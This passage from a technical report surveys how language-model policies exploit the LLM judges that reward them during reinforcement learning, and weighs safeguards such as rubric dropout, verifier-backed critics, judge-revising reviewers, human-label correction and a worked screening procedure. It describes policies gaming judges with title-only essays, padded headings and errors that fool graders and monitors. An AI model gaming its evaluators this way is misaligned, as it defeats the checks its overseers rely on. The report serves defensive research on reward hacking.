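ImageNet used the same labels to score every model. Researchers could choose which model to submit but not the labels, so the main danger was picking a model that had scored well by chance. This sampling error is small on a large test set.

A developer who compares evaluators by how much each one's own scores rise has no common standard. In the earlier worked example, the exploitable judge's scores rose by 0.255 more than the strict judge's, and none of that difference reflected real improvement. Choosing between just two evaluators can therefore mislead a developer much more than picking the luckiest of a thousand models on a test set of 10,000 images, which would inflate accuracy by only 0.014.

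The check that reassured researchers about ImageNet would also fail here. The exploitable judge would show the larger rise on new prompts too, so the ranking of the judges would stay the same even though it was wrong.

The amount of feedback also differs. A researcher who runs a model on a test set typically gets back a single score, and the model never trains on the test labels. During training, an evaluator scores every output, so the policy has far more opportunity to learn the evaluator's mistakes.

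Some ways of choosing an evaluator are less risky than others. Suppose a developer first fixes the criteria for human grading, then trains a policy against each of several judges and compares the policies by their human grades. The judges are like the competing models on ImageNet, with the human grades as the common standard. The developer can still overfit to the graded prompts, but the ImageNet and Kaggle results suggest that this overfitting is often mild when the test set is large.

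This works only if the standard stays fixed. If the human grades show no improvement and the developer switches to a benchmark that does, the developer is doing what the medical researchers did when they changed their outcomes. If the developer also uses the winning judge to confirm the result, the case is closer to the one in Gujarat, where plants chose the auditors who supplied the evidence that the plants were clean.

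## Safeguards and the evidence for them

An agreed standard of human grading stops a developer from switching to a more flattering measure, but the chosen evaluator can still look better than it is. It may have come out ahead by chance, the developer may have reused the same prompts and fitted later choices to them, or the policy may have learned to trigger the evaluator's mistakes. Data splitting deals with chance, and Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the harm from reuse. None of these methods helps with exploitable errors if the same judge supplies all the grades. A safeguard against those errors has to use information that the judge lacks or reduce the reward the policy gets from each error.

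### Measures that the training judge does not supply

The simplest protection is to compare trained policies on an independent measure and ignore how much each evaluator's own score rose. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its program-search system AlphaEvolve, recommends checking the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment and keeping the scoring code in a file the language model cannot see. This advice suits tasks where a program can compute the right score, but the guide reports no tests of it.

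On open-ended tasks, testing on new prompts is not enough if the training judge still scores the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used this as its main check, and found that the reward also rose on held-out prompts. This is evidence against memorisation of the training prompts, but not against exploitation of the judge. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how well the judge agrees with people or with other judges.

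*PersonalPlan* (2026) kept its three evaluation models out of the training reward. It accepted them only after a pilot on 100 examples in which their agreement with two human graders reached a Cohen's κ of at least 0.65. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means complete agreement. This check takes little work and brings in human judgement, but it covers only the kinds of answers in the pilot.

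### A stronger judge at intervals, and Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different company, grade the same test answers. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer, but it needed to grade only about 30 batches over 600 steps. In the medical run, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the score Sonnet gave fell 22 points from its peak.

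The widening gap is more likely to have come from the policy exploiting the training judge than from the stronger judge's errors changing with the policy. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share f of the rubric's criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. All answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established mechanism, that an answer whose lead depends on one criterion will often lose that lead. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 6 weighted points, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5,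 both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the single criterion and 1.2 for the six.

The table shows their results for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B. Apart from the peaks, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and dropout | Stronger judge's peak score | Stronger judge's later score | Gap between judges | Criteria wrongly credited | Training reward, full rubric |
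|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% | 98.0 |
| Medical, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% | 97.8 |
| Medical, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% | 97.6 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% | 95.7 |

A remedy can appear to reduce exploitation only because it slows training, so that the policy has not yet reached the stage at which its answers get worse. The researchers checked for this by comparing scores on the full rubric (last column). The dropout policies scored about as well as the ordinary ones, so they had not simply learned less. But because the scores were so close to 100, this check could miss a moderate slowdown.

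Two further results make it less likely that slowing explains the dropout policy's advantage. The stronger judge scored the 50 percent dropout policy higher than the ordinary one when both had the same rate of wrongly credited criteria. The scores were 31.3 and 28.5 in medicine, at a rate of 40 percent, and 52.5 and 50.8 in science, at a rate of 35 percent. The advantage also lasted when training continued for two full passes through the data.

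Still, dropout prevented only part of the decline. Using the stronger judge to stop the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a policy scoring 67.5, about ten points above the later average with dropout. Most of the available protection therefore came from checking the policy with an independent judge. The self-internalisation gap could provide a similar stopping signal without a second judge.

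The medical gains are also uncertain, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50 percent dropout, where one run averaged 26.2 and another 23.1. The run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 3.1-point difference between runs with identical settings is larger than any medical gain in the study. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing, though they also come from single runs.

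Block Dropout is a variant that removes similar criteria together. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each independently at 50 percent removes all three one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. The researchers report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the setting with two runs of each kind, where comparing the earlier pair of runs instead would give a loss of 1.1 points.

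### Criteria that an outside source can check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds some information about whether an answer is right, which Rubric Dropout does not. It trains a second model, the critic, to find faults that an external validator can confirm. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every possible criterion, which is the same as meeting the one it is most likely to fail, so the critic tries to find that one.

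For short biographies, each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes several biographies of a person.
2. For each one, the critic names a fact that it expects to be wrong.
3. FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia, verifies that fact.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed.

Checking one suspect fact takes far fewer checks than checking them all. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.889 using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 using 438,949 checks, and training against the reward model ArmoRM reached 0.723.

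Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts in place of the validator's | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Critic fixed during training | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

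The contest between policy and critic achieved nothing without real verdicts, so this outside information is essential. Training the critic also matters. With a fixed critic, the policy had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. A developer who selected on that share alone would have chosen the fixed critic.

The study used FactScore both to check facts during training and to measure the final results, although on biographies of different people. It therefore gives clearer evidence that real verdicts help than that the method protects against errors in FactScore itself. The method also requires verifiable claims, so it doesn't apply to many judgements about tone or usefulness.

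### A second model that revises the judge's prompt

Where no such validator exists, another language model can review the judge. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, called Meta Policy Optimization. At fixed intervals, the reviewing model reads the current rubric and a sample of tasks, answers and scores. It looks for scoring errors and loopholes, proposes revisions, and merges them into one new rubric, which the judge uses as training continues.

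In one experiment, a small policy was trained to write essays, with larger Qwen models as judge and reviewer. An expert-written prompt worked fairly well with the 32-billion-parameter judge. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, the policy learned to write only a title, which often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. This happened again in two repeat runs. Policies trained with revised rubrics also sometimes wrote only a title, but the reviewer detected the problem and changed the rubric.

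GPT-4o then compared the finished essays. With the larger judge, the policy trained on revised rubrics had an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1,244, while the policy trained on the same initial prompt without revisions had 1,111. This difference corresponds to winning about 68 percent of comparisons. The method also beat a prompt that people had refined over more than 60 training runs, which suggests it can replace much manual trial and error.

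For essays, the reviewer makes the same kind of judgement as the judge. It comes from the same model family and has no trusted grades to compare scores with. It can still help, because a model asked whether a score is justified may detect a fault that the judge missed. But if both models overrate confident but unsound arguments, the review won't correct the error.

The revised rubrics became stricter, giving the same essays lower scores than earlier versions did. The raw reward still rose, because the revisions added criteria and widened the scoring range, so that rise would be a poor measure of progress even after a useful revision.

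Tests with human labels give some independent support for revising the judge's prompt. On ethical questions, agreement with community verdicts not used in the reward rose from 63.8 percent with the initial prompt to 68.6 percent with the revised one. Results for summaries were mixed. Training with the revised judge produced summaries closer to human-written ones, but GPT-4o preferred those from a policy trained with a prompt it had helped refine. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria, but did not test this.

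Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a language model to look for bad habits that a reward model seems to encourage and periodically write penalties for them. A judge applies these penalties to every training answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before performance on external benchmarks declined. The penalties still depend on a model's judgment, so the result's credibility comes from the external benchmarks.

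### Human labels that correct a judge's average

Human grades can also correct what a judge's scores imply about a policy. Prediction-powered inference does this by having the judge grade many outputs and people grade a random sample of them. In its basic form,

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample.

The exploitable judge from the earlier example gives the trained policy an average score of 0.675, although only 35 percent of the policy's outputs are good. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 outputs and people grade 200 of them. On those 200, the judge averages 0.68 and people average 0.35. Adding the difference of −0.33 to the judge's overall average of 0.675 gives an estimate of 0.345. The method doesn't require the judge's bias to be small, because the human-graded sample measures it.

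A poor judge still saves little human work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human labels as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where n is the number of human labels, N is the number of outputs the judge grades, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades. This applies to a version of the method that gives less weight to a less informative judge. For the exploitable judge, ρ² is about 0.26, so 200 labels are worth about 260. For the random judge with 20 percent false passes, ρ² is about 0.58 and the same 200 labels are worth about 420. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

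Ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores can find differences that do not exist. In a demonstration of Arawjo's software package, evalstats, six models graded 860 pieces of student writing on four topics. Their average grades agreed with those of human graders at a weighted κ of 0.66, about the level that *PersonalPlan* required. A test on the model grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but grades given by trained people to the same writing showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

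With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the sampling of labels 300 times, the uncorrected analysis found the false difference every time, and the corrected one found it 3.7 percent of the time. Adding the judge scores made the estimates about as precise as 47 human labels per topic would have, but it did not reduce false findings, since an analysis using only the human labels also had a rate of 3.7 percent.

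High agreement can even make the problem worse. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, false findings from uncorrected scores were most common when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9, probably because less random noise makes a small systematic bias look statistically significant.

A developer comparing policies would need a random human-graded sample from each one, because the judge's bias may differ between them. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 labels per condition and using separate data to improve the judge. The correction makes the comparison more reliable, but it does not change the reward during training, so the policy can keep exploiting the judge.

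### Treating the problem as institutional design

A more ambitious position is that no single evaluator can anticipate every exploit, so developers should design the whole system of checks much as people design courts. Several parties with different information would examine each training episode. If a task is impossible or an evaluator is broken, the policy could appeal with evidence that a separate verifier can check. It would then have an alternative to exploiting the evaluator when honest work cannot earn a reward.

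After each episode, the policy would report any exploits it had used, and its reward for accurate reporting would be separate from its reward for the task. The evaluator would write its own report, and a higher-level verifier would settle disagreements. Each report would include a probability that the verifier will uphold it, scored by squared error. A claim made with 90 percent confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds, so exaggerating confidence raises the expected penalty. Random audits would include cases where the two reports agree, and a record of past exploits would help the evaluator recognise new ones.

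This argument is strongest in its emphasis on separate roles and random checks. The audit reform in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and repeated measurements without warning, and false reports of compliance fell sharply. But nobody has tested the full proposal on language models, and its many parts would make failures harder to trace. Scoring the other models' probabilities against a higher-level verifier teaches them to predict that verifier, including its mistakes. The system gains outside information only when a verifier checks facts or a person makes the final decision.

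| Safeguard | Error it mainly addresses | Outside information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts for the final estimate | Noise from selection | New cases, but no better judgement | More grading |
| Thresholdout or the Ladder | Repeated reuse | None beyond the holdout | Less detailed feedback |
| Stronger judge at intervals | Exploitable bias | Yes, if its errors differ from the training judge's | Expensive model calls |
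| Rubric Dropout | Exploitable bias | None | Noisier rewards |
| RLAC | Exploitable bias | Yes, from the validator | Training a critic and checking facts |
| Meta Policy Optimization | Exploitable bias | Reference solutions on some tasks, otherwise a second model's opinion | A large reviewing model |
| Prediction-powered inference | Bias in the final comparison | Yes, human grades | A random human-graded sample for each policy |

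### A selection procedure with numbers

Some of these safeguards can be combined so that speed still influences the choice of reward signal. The following procedure, invented for this report as an illustration, assumes eight judges that pass or fail each answer and a starting policy whose answers are good 30 percent of the time.

Before any trial, the developer writes down the eight judges, the version of the prompt each will use, and the rule for choosing among them. The rule is to pick, from the judges that pass a screen, the one whose own score rises most over 100 training steps. It also allows the developer to keep the starting policy if no trained policy proves better.

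**Screen the judges.** People grade answers from the starting policy, and each judge grades the same answers. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that a judge passes. Suppose 5 percent is acceptable and 10 percent is not. The number of bad answers needed to tell these rates apart is approximately

n = [a√(0.10 × 0.90) + b√(0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)².

When testing a single judge, a = 1.645 limits the chance of admitting a judge with a 10 percent rate to 5 percent, and b = 0.842 gives a judge with a 5 percent rate an 80 percent chance of admission. The test then needs about 183 bad answers (n). With eight judges, dividing the permitted 5 percent among them raises a to 2.498 and n to about 350. Since 70 percent of answers are bad, people need to grade about 500 answers, one per prompt. The same grades can be used for all eight judges.

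The developer admits a judge if it passes at most 21 of the 350 bad answers. A judge with an underlying false-positive rate of 10 percent has about a 0.5 percent chance of being admitted, and one with a rate of 5 percent has an 84 percent chance. The other 150 answers are used to measure how often each judge wrongly fails good work. The developer needs a limit on that too, because a judge that fails every answer has a false-positive rate of zero and would otherwise be admitted.

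Published work contains partial precedents. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures each judge's false-positive rate before training, using exactly the same setup as in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' thresholds to give a 5 percent false-positive rate on held-out data, but its false positives are honest answers flagged as exploits. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) argues for validating a judge before using it as a reward, and cites evidence that how deeply a policy exploits a judge is related to the judge's accuracy.

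Suppose five judges pass. The developer trains a copy of the starting policy against each for 100 steps, then applies the written rule to choose by speed. If a judge's false-positive rate is still 5 percent when 35 percent of answers are good, wrongly passed answers make up at most 3.3 percent of the total, so they can add no more than 0.033 to the rise in its score, compared with 0.255 for the exploitable judge in the earlier example. This limit is useful, but an error of 0.033 could still change the ranking of judges whose true gains differ by less than that.

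**Measuring the rate again.** A full check at every stage would be expensive, so the developer uses a smaller one to look for large changes. At steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, people grade about 90 new answers from the current policy, of which about 60 will be bad. Training stops if the judge passes eight or more of those. If the true rate is still 5 percent, a single check stops training by mistake about 1 percent of the time. If the rate has risen to 20 percent, the check detects the change 93 percent of the time, but it detects a rise to 10 percent only a quarter of the time.

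The developer opens a final sample of 1,000 prompts that played no part in any earlier step. People grade the starting and final policies' answers without knowing which policy produced each one. If the share of good answers rises from 30 to 35 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is 5 percentage points, plus or minus about 4. As with data splitting, the interval needs no correction for selection.

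The procedure uses 500 grades for the screen, about 450 for the later checks and 2,000 for the final sample. At five minutes per grade, the 2,950 grades take about 246 hours. For specialist subjects, this grading may cost more than the training itself. A smaller final sample would save most of the money but would often fail to confirm a gain of 5 points.

A team that can collect many human grades might prefer to use them to choose the best policy and ignore speed. That is safer when the policies differ clearly, but reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two policies would take about 8,900 grades per policy. Speed is a reasonable way to choose between judges when their policies are too similar for people to tell apart with a practical number of grades, because a wrong choice then does little harm.

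The screen may also remove the wrong judges, because a judge with rare but exploitable errors can have a lower early false-positive rate than one with more frequent random errors. Rejecting lenient judges can also slow training if the remaining ones wrongly fail more good answers. In *Steering RL Training*, which used monitors to penalise or remove exploits in a coding task, policies trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems, partly because those monitors also penalised or removed honest solutions.

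The same experiments show how quickly a measured rate can become outdated. A judge that identified exploits with 67 percent accuracy on held-out data was only about 50 percent accurate during training. In runs where the policy learned to exploit the tests, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training, though there were too few such runs to establish the cause. Some developers already monitor for such changes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits throughout training and reports a share of confirmed exploits below 2 percent, but that figure excludes any exploits the checks missed.

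More frequent human checks would reveal an outdated false-positive rate sooner, but they would require more grading. They also depend on the graders recognising bad answers. If the policy learns to write errors that persuade the graders too, the measured false-positive rate will stay low while the true rate rises.
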